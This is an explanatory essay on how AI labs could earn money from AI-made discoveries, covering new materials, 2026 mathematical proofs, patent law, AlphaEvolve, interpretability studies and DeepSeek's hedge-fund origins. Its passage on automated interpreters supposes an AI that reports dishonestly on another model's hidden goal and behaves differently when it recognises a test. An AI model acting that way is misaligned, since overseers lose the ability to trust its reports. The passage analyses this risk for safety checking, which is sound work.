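Of the four companies, Orbital comes closest to selling discoveries instead of model access. It gives away a version of its model, Orb, trained on public data, and keeps another, trained on its own data, for designing its products. "We don't sell that software," Godwin told Kahn. Godwin has said he left DeepMind because it was not going to set up a materials and hardware company itself.

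Orb simulates how atoms behave. Orbital used it to screen hundreds of thousands of candidates for a liquid that could cool racks of AI chips without PFAS, which regulators in the US and Europe increasingly restrict. Orbital has since synthesised a family of the molecules, found a contract manufacturer, and begun qualification with major chip suppliers. Godwin says this took months and far less than $100 million. He plans to launch the coolant in 2027, with a refrigeration system that Orbital is also building.

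If the chip suppliers approve the coolant, Orbital will collect the whole sale price instead of a royalty. It will also have to pay for manufacturing and support, and its latest funding round was only $50 million. Data centres are a good first market because their owners are spending heavily and replace their equipment often. A maker of aircraft or bridges would take much longer to try a new material.

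### Why materials usually pay less than drugs

The absence of clinical trials also makes a material easier to copy. A rival who alters a patented cathode, perhaps by swapping some of one element for a similar one, only has to satisfy a customer's engineers, whereas an altered drug molecule has to go through its own trials.

New materials also usually have thinner profit margins than drugs. A patented drug can sell for many times what it costs to make, whereas a car maker will pay extra for a new cathode only for its improvement over the one it already buys. Even a better product may wait years for its first large order, because switching can force a factory to adjust its machines and repeat its tests, and a hidden fault could lead to a recall.

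Lithium iron phosphate illustrates how the money from a new material goes mainly to its manufacturers rather than its discoverers. John Goodenough's group at the University of Texas identified it as a cathode material in the 1990s. It conducts electricity poorly, and became practical only after other researchers coated the particles with carbon and manufacturers learned to make them very small. The university sued the Japanese company NTT over the rights and settled for $30 million in 2008. About half of the world's electric-car battery capacity now uses the material. Chinese companies make nearly all of it and have earned far more than that settlement.

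Suppose a chemicals company sells $200 million a year of a coating that an AI lab discovered, and makes a 10% profit. If the lab receives a quarter of the profit, as under the old rule of thumb, it earns $5 million a year, a tenth of the royalty on the successful drug in the earlier example. Ten annual payments starting in five years would be worth about $21 million today at a 10% discount rate. With a one-in-five chance that the coating reaches those sales, the royalty is worth about $4 million, less than half as much as the drug royalty, even though the money comes sooner and the odds are better.

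### Materials that could command a high price

A few materials would be valuable enough to be exceptions. Superconductors carry electricity without producing heat, but the known ones need extreme cold. Periodic hopes to overcome that limit, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). US power lines lose about 5% of the electricity they carry, worth very roughly $10 billion a year at wholesale prices. Makers of MRI scanners and fusion reactors would also pay a lot for magnets that need less cooling. GNoME's list includes 52,000 layered compounds that might lead to better superconductors and 528 that might conduct lithium ions in batteries, according to The Next Web (2023), but researchers still have to make and test them.

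Making money from a new superconductor would be hard even after a real discovery. In 1987 physicists found a ceramic that superconducts when cooled with liquid nitrogen, which is cheap. But the ceramic was brittle, and manufacturers needed about two decades to make it into long, usable wire. A lab's 20-year patent on a similar compound could expire just as large sales began. The lab would also need later patents on the wire and the manufacturing process, or a process it could keep secret, and enough money to develop both the wire and the process.

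A catalyst, which speeds up a chemical reaction, may be a better prospect because the customer can measure what it saves. If a chemical plant spends $500 million a year on raw materials and a new catalyst cuts that by 2%, the plant saves $10 million a year. A supplier that kept a quarter of the savings from 20 such plants would earn $50 million a year, as much as the drug royalty. Catalysts also wear out, so customers have to keep buying them, and rivals can struggle to work out how the supplier made them.

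Companies already buy AI-designed catalysts on a small scale. Biomatter, in Lithuania, designs enzymes, the proteins that act as catalysts in living things. It has delivered more than 50 enzymes to over 25 business customers, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Biomatter raises $18 million to speed up AI enzyme design* (2026). Its customers include AstraZeneca, BASF and Sanofi, according to Dina's *Lithuania’s Biomatter raises $18M for AI enzyme design and a US push* (2026). These deliveries cast doubt on Godwin's claim that Orbital's coolant would be the first AI-designed molecule on the market in any industry. However, a custom enzyme may never go into regular production, because one that works in the laboratory can lose its activity at factory temperatures or work too slowly for production.

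## Mathematical proofs and algorithms

A proof costs almost nothing to copy and needs no factory, unlike a new coolant or catalyst, which customers also have to test. Some of AI's greatest discoveries of 2026 were in mathematics and computer science, but the labs published them for free and earned no direct revenue from them.

### Three discoveries that anyone can read

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid. It is unclear whether customers could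 already use the version of Claude that Alpöge worked with.

An internal OpenAI model found the fastest possible way, in theory, to multiply two large matrices, which are grids of numbers. The ordinary method takes about n³ steps for grids with n rows and columns, and by 2024 researchers had cut the exponent from 3 to about 2.371. OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, on 2 October and a proof that no method can have a lower exponent on 24 November (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). Both papers are free to read, and OpenAI had not released the model.

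OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October, again with models that customers could not use. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver must set n switches on or off to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three switches. Trying every combination can take 2ⁿ attempts, and most computer scientists believed that any method would need exponentially more time as the puzzle grew. According to Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026), OpenAI made its manuscript and Lean files public. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) is licensed for anyone to reuse, even commercially, with credit.

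None of these results has an obvious customer. Mathematicians who needed the Riemann hypothesis had long assumed it, and computers had already checked more than ten trillion cases. The matrix result seems more lucrative because AI models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, but Maier concludes that it would not change practical computing. For matrices with 10,000 rows, n³ is a trillion and n^2.25 is a billion, but the exponent only describes how the work grows with the size of the matrix. A method with a low exponent can need so many extra steps that it is slower than the ordinary one at every practical size.

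The 3-SAT algorithm is even further from use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 switches and conditions, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million prize for the Riemann hypothesis, which is what Anthropic earns in about eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. The institute waits at least two years after publication before paying.

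Competition would also have kept the price down. Anthropic's model found the core 3-SAT algorithm on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI announced its own. The successful run produced 14 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model writes), which would cost a customer $700 at $50 per million. This leaves out failed attempts and the far larger cost of training the model, but another lab with an equally good model would have little reason to pay much more than it would cost to repeat the search itself.

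### Arrow's paradox

Even a discovery with an eager buyer can be hard to sell. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) explains why.

Suppose a lab tells a delivery company that it has a better way of planning routes, and asks for $10 million. The company wants to see the method first, because it can't otherwise tell what the method is worth for its own vans. If the lab refuses, the company has to guess and will probably offer too little. If the lab agrees, the company no longer needs to buy the method, because it has then, in Arrow's words, "in effect acquired it without cost".

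A sale creates a second problem, because the buyer can pass the method on for almost nothing. The lab could keep the method to itself, but Arrow pointed out that the discoverer may be badly placed to exploit it. For example, an AI lab that finds a better way to route delivery vans has no delivery business in which to use it.

Property rights can help, because a lab that legally owns the method can show it to the company and sue if the company uses it without paying. Arrow expected this to work only partly, since using information tends to reveal it, employees carry it to new jobs, and the boundaries of an idea are hard to define. He thought basic research, whose results mainly help other researchers, was "especially unlikely to be rewarded". All three of the 2026 results are basic research in this sense. Arrow concluded that reaching the ideal amount of research would require funding from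 governments or other bodies that don't have to make a profit.

Arrow also noted that buyers may rely on the average value of similar information they have bought before. Isomorphic's partners did something similar when they paid upfront for molecules that did not yet exist, based on the company's reputation. Model access avoids most of the paradox because customers can try the model on a small problem before subscribing, and they already have any results they later find with it.

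### Selling a proof without showing it

Mathematicians faced this problem long before Arrow described it. In 1535 Niccolò Tartaglia won a public contest in Venice by solving 30 cubic equations that a rival had set him, which showed that he had a working method without revealing it. Four years later he told the method to Gerolamo Cardano, who promised to keep it secret. Cardano published it in 1545, after learning that another mathematician had found it before Tartaglia.

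A lab today could do better than Tartaglia at the first stage by agreeing with a buyer on the exact statement of a theorem and giving the Lean proof to a third party that both trust. The third party would run Comparator, a program that, as Maier explains, checks whether a Lean proof establishes exactly a given statement. The buyer would then know the proof was valid without seeing it. This would be useful because unchecked proofs can be wrong. In October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had been checked in Lean, after someone found a sign error.

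The lab could also publish a cryptographic commitment, a short code calculated from the proof file. The code reveals nothing useful about the file, but the lab cannot later swap in a different file that produces the same code. The commitment shows only that the lab had the file on a certain date, which helps in a dispute over who was first. To show that the file contains a valid proof, the lab would need a zero-knowledge proof, a technique from the 1980s for convincing someone that a check succeeds while revealing nothing else. Producing one for 17 million lines of Lean would take a lot of computing.

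These techniques establish that the proof is correct, but not how much it is worth to a buyer. They may even make the proof of a theorem harder to sell. Once the lab has convinced everyone that the Riemann hypothesis is true, people can rely on it without seeing the proof, so only those who want to understand why it is true still need to buy it.

Announcing an algorithm reveals that a faster method exists and roughly how fast it is, which makes the search much easier for competitors. OpenAI published its matrix method in full. Within weeks, according to Maier, Rafael Pass had found an independent proof and others had extended the result. By 27 October, Shpilka had written an explanation for other researchers, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026). Because the method was already public, the speed of this response is better evidence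 of how easily mathematicians can rework a known idea than of how easily they could find one from an announcement alone.

The seller may also not know everything a proof contains. To prove its November result, OpenAI's model first established a new limit on how efficiently a circuit can decide whether all the items in a list are different. Researchers had been looking for a limit that strong since the 1970s. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two outside mathematicians noticed the new limit after publication. If OpenAI had sold the paper privately, it would have set the price without knowing about one of the paper's best results.

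A practical algorithm is easier to sell than a theorem because a buyer can test it without seeing how it works. The lab can run a delivery company's real routes through the algorithm on its own computers and let the company measure the fuel it saves. As long as nobody else works out the method, this avoids Arrow's paradox, which is that buyers can't judge what information is worth until they see it, and no longer need to pay for it once they have.

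### What a discoverer can own

US courts do not allow patents on abstract ideas, including mathematics. In *Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972), the Supreme Court refused a patent on a way of converting numbers from one binary format to another, because it would in practice have covered the algorithm itself. In *Parker v. Flook* (1978), the Court refused one on a formula for updating alarm limits in a chemical plant. But in *Diamond v. Diehr* (1981), it allowed a patent on a process that used a well-known equation to decide when to open a rubber-moulding press, because the equation was only part of an improved industrial process.

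The leading case now is *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), which concerned a computerised way of settling financial trades. Under its test, a court first asks whether the patent is directed to an abstract idea. If so, the court asks whether the patent adds something inventive, and running the idea on an ordinary computer is not enough. European law similarly excludes mathematical methods "as such", but allows patents on technical uses of them, such as controlling a machine.

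OpenAI could not have patented the exponent 9/4, though it might have patented a new chip design based on the method. Copyright would protect the wording of a proof or the code of a program, but anyone could express the same idea in different words or code.

An algorithm with a commercial use can still earn a lot. Stanford University owned the patent on PageRank, the method that Larry Page developed there for ranking web pages, and licensed it to Google in return for shares that it later sold for $336 million. Stanford obtained the patent well before *Alice*, and a court might be less likely to uphold a similar one today. The shares were worth so much because Google built a huge advertising business around search, and an algorithm alone does not come with such a business.

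The other option is trade secrecy. US law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. This protection can cover mathematics and can last indefinitely. But the owner can sue only somebody who obtained the secret improperly, such as by bribing an employee. A rival may use the same algorithm if it discovers the algorithm independently or works it out from a product on sale. Independent discovery is a serious risk because several labs are running similar models on similar problems. Departing employees are another risk, because California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop staff from joining a competitor.

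### When an AI is the inventor

Molecules and materials are patentable in principle, but a patent needs a human inventor. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, tested this by filing applications that named his AI system, DABUS, as the only inventor of a food container and a flashing light. The European Patent Office's board of appeal ruled against him in 2021, as did a US federal appeals court in 2022 and the UK Supreme Court in 2023.

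None of these decisions prevents people from patenting inventions they made with AI. The UK judges noted that Thaler had not claimed to be an inventor who used DABUS as a tool. In November 2025 the US Patent and Trademark Office issued guidance that treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. The guidance applies the ordinary US test for an inventor, whether a person formed a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The European Patent Office requires applicants to name a person as the inventor but does not check that the named person made the invention.

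A chemist who chooses the target, rejects most of a model's suggestions and alters the best molecule has a good claim to be an inventor. The claim is weaker if the chemist types in a goal and receives the final structure. Patent examiners usually accept the names on an application, so a dispute over inventorship is more likely to arise years later, when a generic drug maker wants to cancel the patent on a successful drug. Its lawyers would ask for the records of what the model did.

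Publicizing a model's independence can weaken a lab's claim to own the discovery. Anthropic's paper on 3-SAT states that the model found the core algorithm with "no human input". That is impressive in mathematics, where no patent was available, but the same statement about a drug molecule would be close to an admission that no human invented it.

Drug companies have some protection even without a patent. For about five years after approving a new small-molecule drug, or 12 years for a biological drug such as an antibody, US regulators will not approve a copy that relies on the original company's trial data. This protection does not depend on who invented the drug. A new battery material gets no such protection, so a lab that lets its model work alone has more to lose in materials than in drugs, unless it can keep the manufacturing process secret.

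### AlphaEvolve and the value of private use

Private use can suit a large enough company, although Arrow thought it might not help a discoverer much. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system for improving algorithms. An engineer supplies a working program and a second program that scores it, for example by measuring how fast it runs. Versions of Google's Gemini model then propose changes to the code. AlphaEvolve runs each new version, keeps the promising ones, and feeds some of them back to Gemini as starting points for further changes. After many rounds, the best program may be one that no engineer would have thought of. The approach works only where a computer can score the result.

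Google used AlphaEvolve to improve how it assigns jobs to the machines in its data centres. A machine can run out of processors while it still has plenty of free memory, which then sits idle. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for choosing between machines. If a job would take a fraction *c* of a machine's free processors and a fraction *m* of its free memory, the machine's score is:

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

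The sum of the last two terms is smallest when *c* and *m* are equal, so the formula favours machines on which the job would use up both resources at the same rate. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free scores −3, because the job would take half of each. A machine with 4 processors and 64 gigabytes free scores about −4.9, so the job goes to the first machine. Putting it on the second would have left 56 gigabytes of memory free but only 2 processors to use it.

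Google reported that the formula recovers an average of 0.7% of its computing capacity worldwide. The value of this capacity can only be estimated. Google's parent, Alphabet, recorded about $21 billion of depreciation on buildings and equipment in 2025, mostly for data centres and servers, and 0.7% of that is about $150 million. Alphabet also spent about $91 billion on new buildings and equipment that year. If the formula let it buy 0.7% less, it saved about $640 million. The true value is probably between these two estimates.

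AlphaEvolve also found a 23% speedup for one of the calculations used to train Gemini, which cut total training time by 1%. The calculation must therefore have taken only about a twentieth of the training time. If Google spends $5 billion a year on computing to train Gemini, it saves $50 million, as much as the successful drug in the earlier example earns in royalties.

These discoveries are far more modest than a new exponent for matrix multiplication, but they are worth more because they work on the machines Google owns. The savings still amount to less than 0.2% of Alphabet's revenue of about $400 billion. Smaller users would also save less. A lab that spends $1 billion a year on computing would save $7 million if it achieved the same 0.7%, but it would probably achieve less because AlphaEvolve fitted the formula to Google's own mix of jobs. For the same reason, Google lost little by publishing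 the formula in its paper.

In December 2025 Google began offering AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers, who supply their own program and a way to score it. This is model access, and it makes sense for Google because the possible savings in other companies' factories, warehouses and data centres are much larger than in its own, and Google doesn't know enough about most of those businesses to find the savings alone.

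### What the labs get from free results

Publishing mathematics can still help a lab make money, mostly by helping it sell its models. On 6 October OpenAI released results from an internal model. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) counted 722 papers. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive consumer product. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it was working to release the model. The papers therefore also advertised the model, at unusually low cost, before customers could buy it.

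OpenAI made a similar connection after an internal model solved one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's favourite problems in geometry. OpenAI quoted the mathematician Noga Alon, who called the solution "an outstanding achievement", and on the same page offered academic researchers free access to ChatGPT Pro. Some of those researchers will presumably persuade their universities to pay for it later. A lab that never sold access could not benefit in this way and would have to use its reputation to attract partners and investors, as Isomorphic did with AlphaFold's.

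The effect on recruitment is harder to measure, but mathematicians who want to work on the hardest problems have an obvious reason to join a lab if outsiders cannot use its best model. AI companies have offered a few researchers pay worth tens of millions of dollars. If one of them accepted slightly less because of a lab's famous proof, the lab could save more than the $1 million Clay prize.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. He compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of partly enriched uranium. If governments come to agree with him, a lab's most impressive results could bring tighter regulation as well as customers.

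Such results may matter more to investors than to potential buyers. For a company worth $1 trillion, a 0.1% rise in the share price adds $1 billion to its value. But Anthropic celebrated its first day of trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to a photo caption in Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). Alpöge announced the proof the next day, too late to raise the price at which Anthropic had sold its shares. He called the timing "horrible" but said he could not bear to wait, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026). Any later rise would benefit existing shareholders, and would raise money for Anthropic only if it sold more shares.

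## Discoveries found by studying a model's internals

With microscope AI, researchers look inside a trained model for something it has learned that people do not yet know. The labs obtained their proofs and algorithms differently, by giving a model a problem and checking its answer. Microscope AI has had a few successes, in chess and biology, but nobody appears to have sold a discovery made this way.

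### How researchers read a model

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them from layer to layer until it produces an output. Researchers begin by recording the activations for thousands of inputs.

They then look for directions, which are patterns in the activations that stand for concepts. Suppose a layer has three activations. Photos with a beak give values around (2, 1, 5), and photos without one give values around (2, 3, 1). The direction (0, 0, 1) scores each photo by its third activation alone, so photos with beaks score about 5 and the others about 1. This direction is a good candidate for how the network represents beaks.

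To find concepts they don't already know to look for, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each set of the model's activations from a few items in a long list. Many of these items, called features, each correspond to a single concept. Someone has to work out which concept, usually by looking at the inputs that activate the feature most.

A network may represent a concept without using it, so researchers also strengthen or delete the direction and see whether the output changes. Finally, they have to turn the direction, a list of numbers, into something a person can use, such as a formula or a set of examples.

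### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became far stronger than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found many human chess concepts in the program's activations. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that humans did not have.

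They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger, preferred different moves. Those positions probably called for something the program had learned late in its training. Before moving, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the line it chose with lines it rejected, and looked for the simplest direction *v* that could explain the choice:

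minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t

Here zₜ⁺ is the list of activations *t* moves into the chosen line, and zₜ⁻ is the list at the same point in a rejected line. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results, as in the beak example. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the numbers in *v*, ignoring minus signs, and keeping it small makes most of them zero. If AlphaZero chose a line to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

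Fewer than 2% of the candidate concepts passed both of the researchers' tests. The first test removed the 97.6% that the researchers could not teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet know them. The second removed 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's own games did not explain those concepts consistently better than human games did.

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried puzzles based on 13 of the concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts.

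| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players went from solving 25% of the puzzles to solving 47%, with a puzzle counted as solved if they chose AlphaZero's move. They improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because whole-number changes on 13 concepts with this average and mix of results would give at least 0.3. Even so, chance alone would rarely produce such a gain.

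A bigger weakness is that no grandmaster practised on ordinary AlphaZero positions for comparison. The grandmasters may have learned the concepts, or they may just have realised that these puzzles called for strange moves. Schut and colleagues did make that comparison for the student program, which learned faster from a concept's own examples. The grandmasters' scores may, however, understate what they learned. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that in the final round they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one.

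In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn could chase it away, while the grandmaster moved it straight to the square it would have retreated to. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. Schut and colleagues tried to describe the concept behind this plan, but warned that their description might not fully capture it. A buyer of such a concept would get a set of examples and have to work out the lesson from them.

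### What Go players learned

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, had raised a doubt about microscope AI a few years earlier, in a review of Hubinger's post on Olah's views. By then, Go players had spent a couple of years with freely available programs stronger than AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol. Players had changed their opinions about corner openings after seeing how the programs played, and the programs' estimates of who was winning made games easier to review. But to Filan's knowledge, nobody had learned anything new about Go from the programs' internals. Researchers did not know whether the programs had learned the mathematics of the late endgame, the one part of Go that mathematicians had worked out. Filan was not sure whether this was for lack of trying.

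The chess study partly answers Olah, because the researchers used AlphaZero's activations to find which positions belonged together. But the grandmasters learned by studying the program's moves, as Go players had, though with better-chosen examples. They never saw the directions in its activations. The method also depended on AlphaZero searching for winning moves, so it was not the purely predictive model that Olah had in mind.

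Filan also questioned Olah's hope that better models would be easier to interpret. He pointed out that people have many simple concepts, yet neuroscientists find it hard to recover them from the brain's wiring.

### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire, an interpretability company in San Francisco, has come closer to a discovery that somebody could sell. It worked with Prima Mente, a neuroscience start-up whose model, Pleiades, learned to predict human DNA sequences and methylation, the chemical tags on DNA that help switch genes on and off. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood, and Prima Mente used Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from these fragments. The model did this well, but the company did not know which signals it relied on.

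Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how its researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on Pleiades and traced the model's diagnoses back to the autoencoder's features. Nine features accounted for most of the diagnostic performance, and all closely tracked the length of the DNA fragments. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most. Scientists already study fragment length as a sign of cancer, but had not systematically tried it for Alzheimer's.

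Goodfire then built a simple test that does not need Pleiades. The company took seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of DNA and kept the 11 of these 2,478 measurements that most consistently separated patients from healthy people. It fitted a standard statistical formula to data from 81 people, about half of them with Alzheimer's, and tried the formula on 25 people from a separate study. For comparison, it built similar tests from signals that other scientists had proposed.

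| What the test measures | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Which cell types the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The score is the chance that the test ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Fragment length scored highest of the three signals, but with only 25 people, the intervals overlap so much that the true difference could be small.

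Goodfire also cautions that the model may have picked up an artefact of how the samples were collected. For example, blood that stands too long before processing accumulates long DNA fragments from dying white blood cells. If a clinic processed samples from patients more slowly than those from healthy volunteers, fragment length would seem to predict the disease. The result on a separate group makes this less likely, but only larger studies and laboratory work can rule it out. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection* says experimental validation is under way.

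Prima Mente may not need the simple test to make money. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that Pleiades itself had an 89% success rate in detecting early-stage Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, or 97% when combined with protein markers. These figures can't be compared directly with Goodfire's scores, but they suggest that a company could sell the model's diagnoses without ever explaining how it reaches them. The explanation helps with later research, because Prima Mente had to decide which of thousands of possible biomarkers deserved expensive laboratory time, and it also hoped to find drug targets.

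### Reading a model of the genome

Goodfire has also studied Evo 2, a genome model from the non-profit Arc Institute. According to Contrary Research, which profiles private companies, Goodfire found features in the model that match known parts of the genome, such as the boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches of a gene. Nobody had trained Evo 2 to label these, so the match is good evidence that the technique finds real biology. But biologists already knew about these parts of the genome, so no customer would pay for the findings.

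Goodfire later built EVEE with the Mayo Clinic. It uses Evo 2's internals to predict the effects of 4.2 million genetic variants and suggest how each variant might cause its effects. AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools* describes these predictions and suggestions as research outputs, not diagnoses. EVEE is free to use, and someone who knows the gene in question still needs to test its suggestions.

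### Who has paid for this

Most of the money in these projects has gone to the company that interprets the model, not to anyone selling a finding. SiliconANGLE (2026) names Prima Mente as one of Goodfire's first customers. Goodfire supplied its software and placed its scientists in Prima Mente's team. Goodfire's accounts of the project mention no royalty or other share in the biomarkers.

Goodfire has also sold something close to ordinary model access. In 2025 it charged $0.35 to $1.90 per million tokens for Ember, a service for finding and adjusting features inside Meta's open Llama models, according to Contrary Research. Reticular, a smaller competitor, offers similar tools for models of proteins.

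Goodfire raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation in February 2026. Its announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, presents scientific discovery as one of two main uses for its platform. The other, designing and monitoring AI models, seems to be what attracted the largest potential buyer. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that OpenAI's leaders talked to Goodfire while their staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches. Olah had hoped that microscopes might make agents unnecessary, but OpenAI wanted help with agents it was already running.

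No one appears to have licensed a discovery from a model's internals as of early December 2026, partly because the best examples are so new and partly because this method tends to uncover facts about nature, which are hard to patent. In *Mayo v. Prometheus* (2012), the US Supreme Court rejected a patent on using the level of a drug's breakdown products in a patient's blood to adjust the dose, because the link between that level and the right dose was a law of nature. A patent on a link between fragment length and Alzheimer's could fail for the same reason. Prima Mente could still patent a new laboratory technique for the test, or a drug for a target it found this way.

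Prima Mente has won prize money for AI that does research, rather than for knowledge that people extracted from a model. It shared first place in an AD Data Initiative competition with a team that had built an AI co-scientist, according to the initiative's *Alzheimer's Disease Data Initiative Doubles $1M Prize Competition for Agentic AI Solutions*.

### The experts' time

Neither Schut and colleagues nor Goodfire published how many hours their findings took. The grandmasters looked at puzzles 156 times, including repeats. If they spent 15 minutes each time, that is 39 hours, or about five hours for each of the eight concepts on which they improved. This leaves out the researchers' work, which probably took far longer. Five hours is not much, but very few people can play chess at that level, and a new concept in biology needs someone who understands both the science and the network.

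If a sparse autoencoder found a million features and a person needed ten minutes to interpret each one, labelling them all by hand would take about 83 working years. If a language model could do the same job by reading 20,000 tokens per feature, at $5 per million tokens, it would cost $100,000.

Automatic labelling of neurons has improved. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises recent Goodfire research on neurons in language models. Most neurons seemed to have a single role, and automatically written explanations could predict when they would fire. According to the post, nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the techniques work on those labs' private models.

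Researchers disagree about how far this will go. Goodfire's Nick Cammarata, who coined the term "microscope AI", argued in October 2026 that researchers had mistaken orderly networks for tangled ones. For example, he concluded that a neuron in an old image model responded to both cars and cats because it was detecting a V shape they share. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the argument little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

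Even good automatic labels would help least with the most valuable discoveries. A language model can easily recognise a feature that tracks fragment length, because the idea already has a name. Schut and colleagues point out that a new concept may need a new word, and that describing it in existing language will make it sound familiar. An automatic labeller could therefore label a new disease mechanism as the nearest known one, leading researchers to overlook it.

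### When a model does the interpreting

An automated interpreter is itself an agent if it chooses inputs, runs experiments on another model and decides what to report, and microscope AI was meant to avoid agents. A lab could limit the danger by using a fairly weak interpreter to study a stronger model that never acts. But if Olah is right that superhuman models' concepts become alien, a weak interpreter may miss the ones most worth selling.

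An AI model that is good at interpreting other models' internals would weaken the commercial case for studying those internals. If it can recognise a new disease mechanism in another model's activations, it can probably look for one directly in the medical data. The lab would then be using a model as a researcher, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, and could do without the model under study.

People can check a scientific finding without trusting the automated interpreter that proposed it. If a language model had suggested fragment length, Goodfire could have tested the same 11 measurements on the same 25 people. Safety claims are harder to check. Hubinger's version of microscope AI requires the lab to confirm that the model under study only predicts. If the interpreter reports no sign of a goal in the model, the lab has to decide whether the interpreter was skilled enough to detect a goal and whether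 its report is honest. Researchers can measure its skill by hiding a goal in a test model and seeing whether the interpreter finds it. That tells them less about honesty, because a capable interpreter may recognise the test and behave differently when the goal is real.

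## DeepSeek and trading profits

A company that trades on its own model's price predictions avoids Arrow's paradox, because nobody else sees a prediction before the company profits from it. The Chinese AI lab DeepSeek began with money earned this way.

### A hedge fund's AI lab

Liang Wenfeng, an engineer by training, founded High-Flyer in 2015 as a quantitative hedge fund, which uses computer models to choose its trades. Such models typically use recent prices and trading volumes for thousands of shares to estimate how each will perform over the next few hours or days. The estimates are only slightly better than guesses, but the fund makes so many trades that small advantages add up.

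虎嗅网's *到底是不是量化惹的祸？* (2026) credits Liang as the first in China to use deep learning in trading, on computing clusters High-Flyer built itself. An early cluster had about 1,100 graphics chips. *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (Ma, 2025) reports that Liang began buying Nvidia chips by the thousand in 2021, and the next cluster had about 10,000 of them. High-Flyer therefore already owned a large stock of advanced chips when the US restricted their export to China in October 2022.

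Liang set up DeepSeek in July 2023 to build general AI models, and High-Flyer funded it from its research budget. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder Liang’s funds surge 57% as China quants boom* (2026) reports that the fund managed more than 70 billion yuan (about $10 billion) and returned an average of 56.6% in 2025. Li Minghong, an investment director at another firm, estimated that High-Flyer could have brought in more than $700 million in fees, assuming it charges 1% of assets and 20% of gains. The true figure could be lower, because some Chinese funds charge the 20% only on gains above a share index.

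### What DeepSeek's models cost

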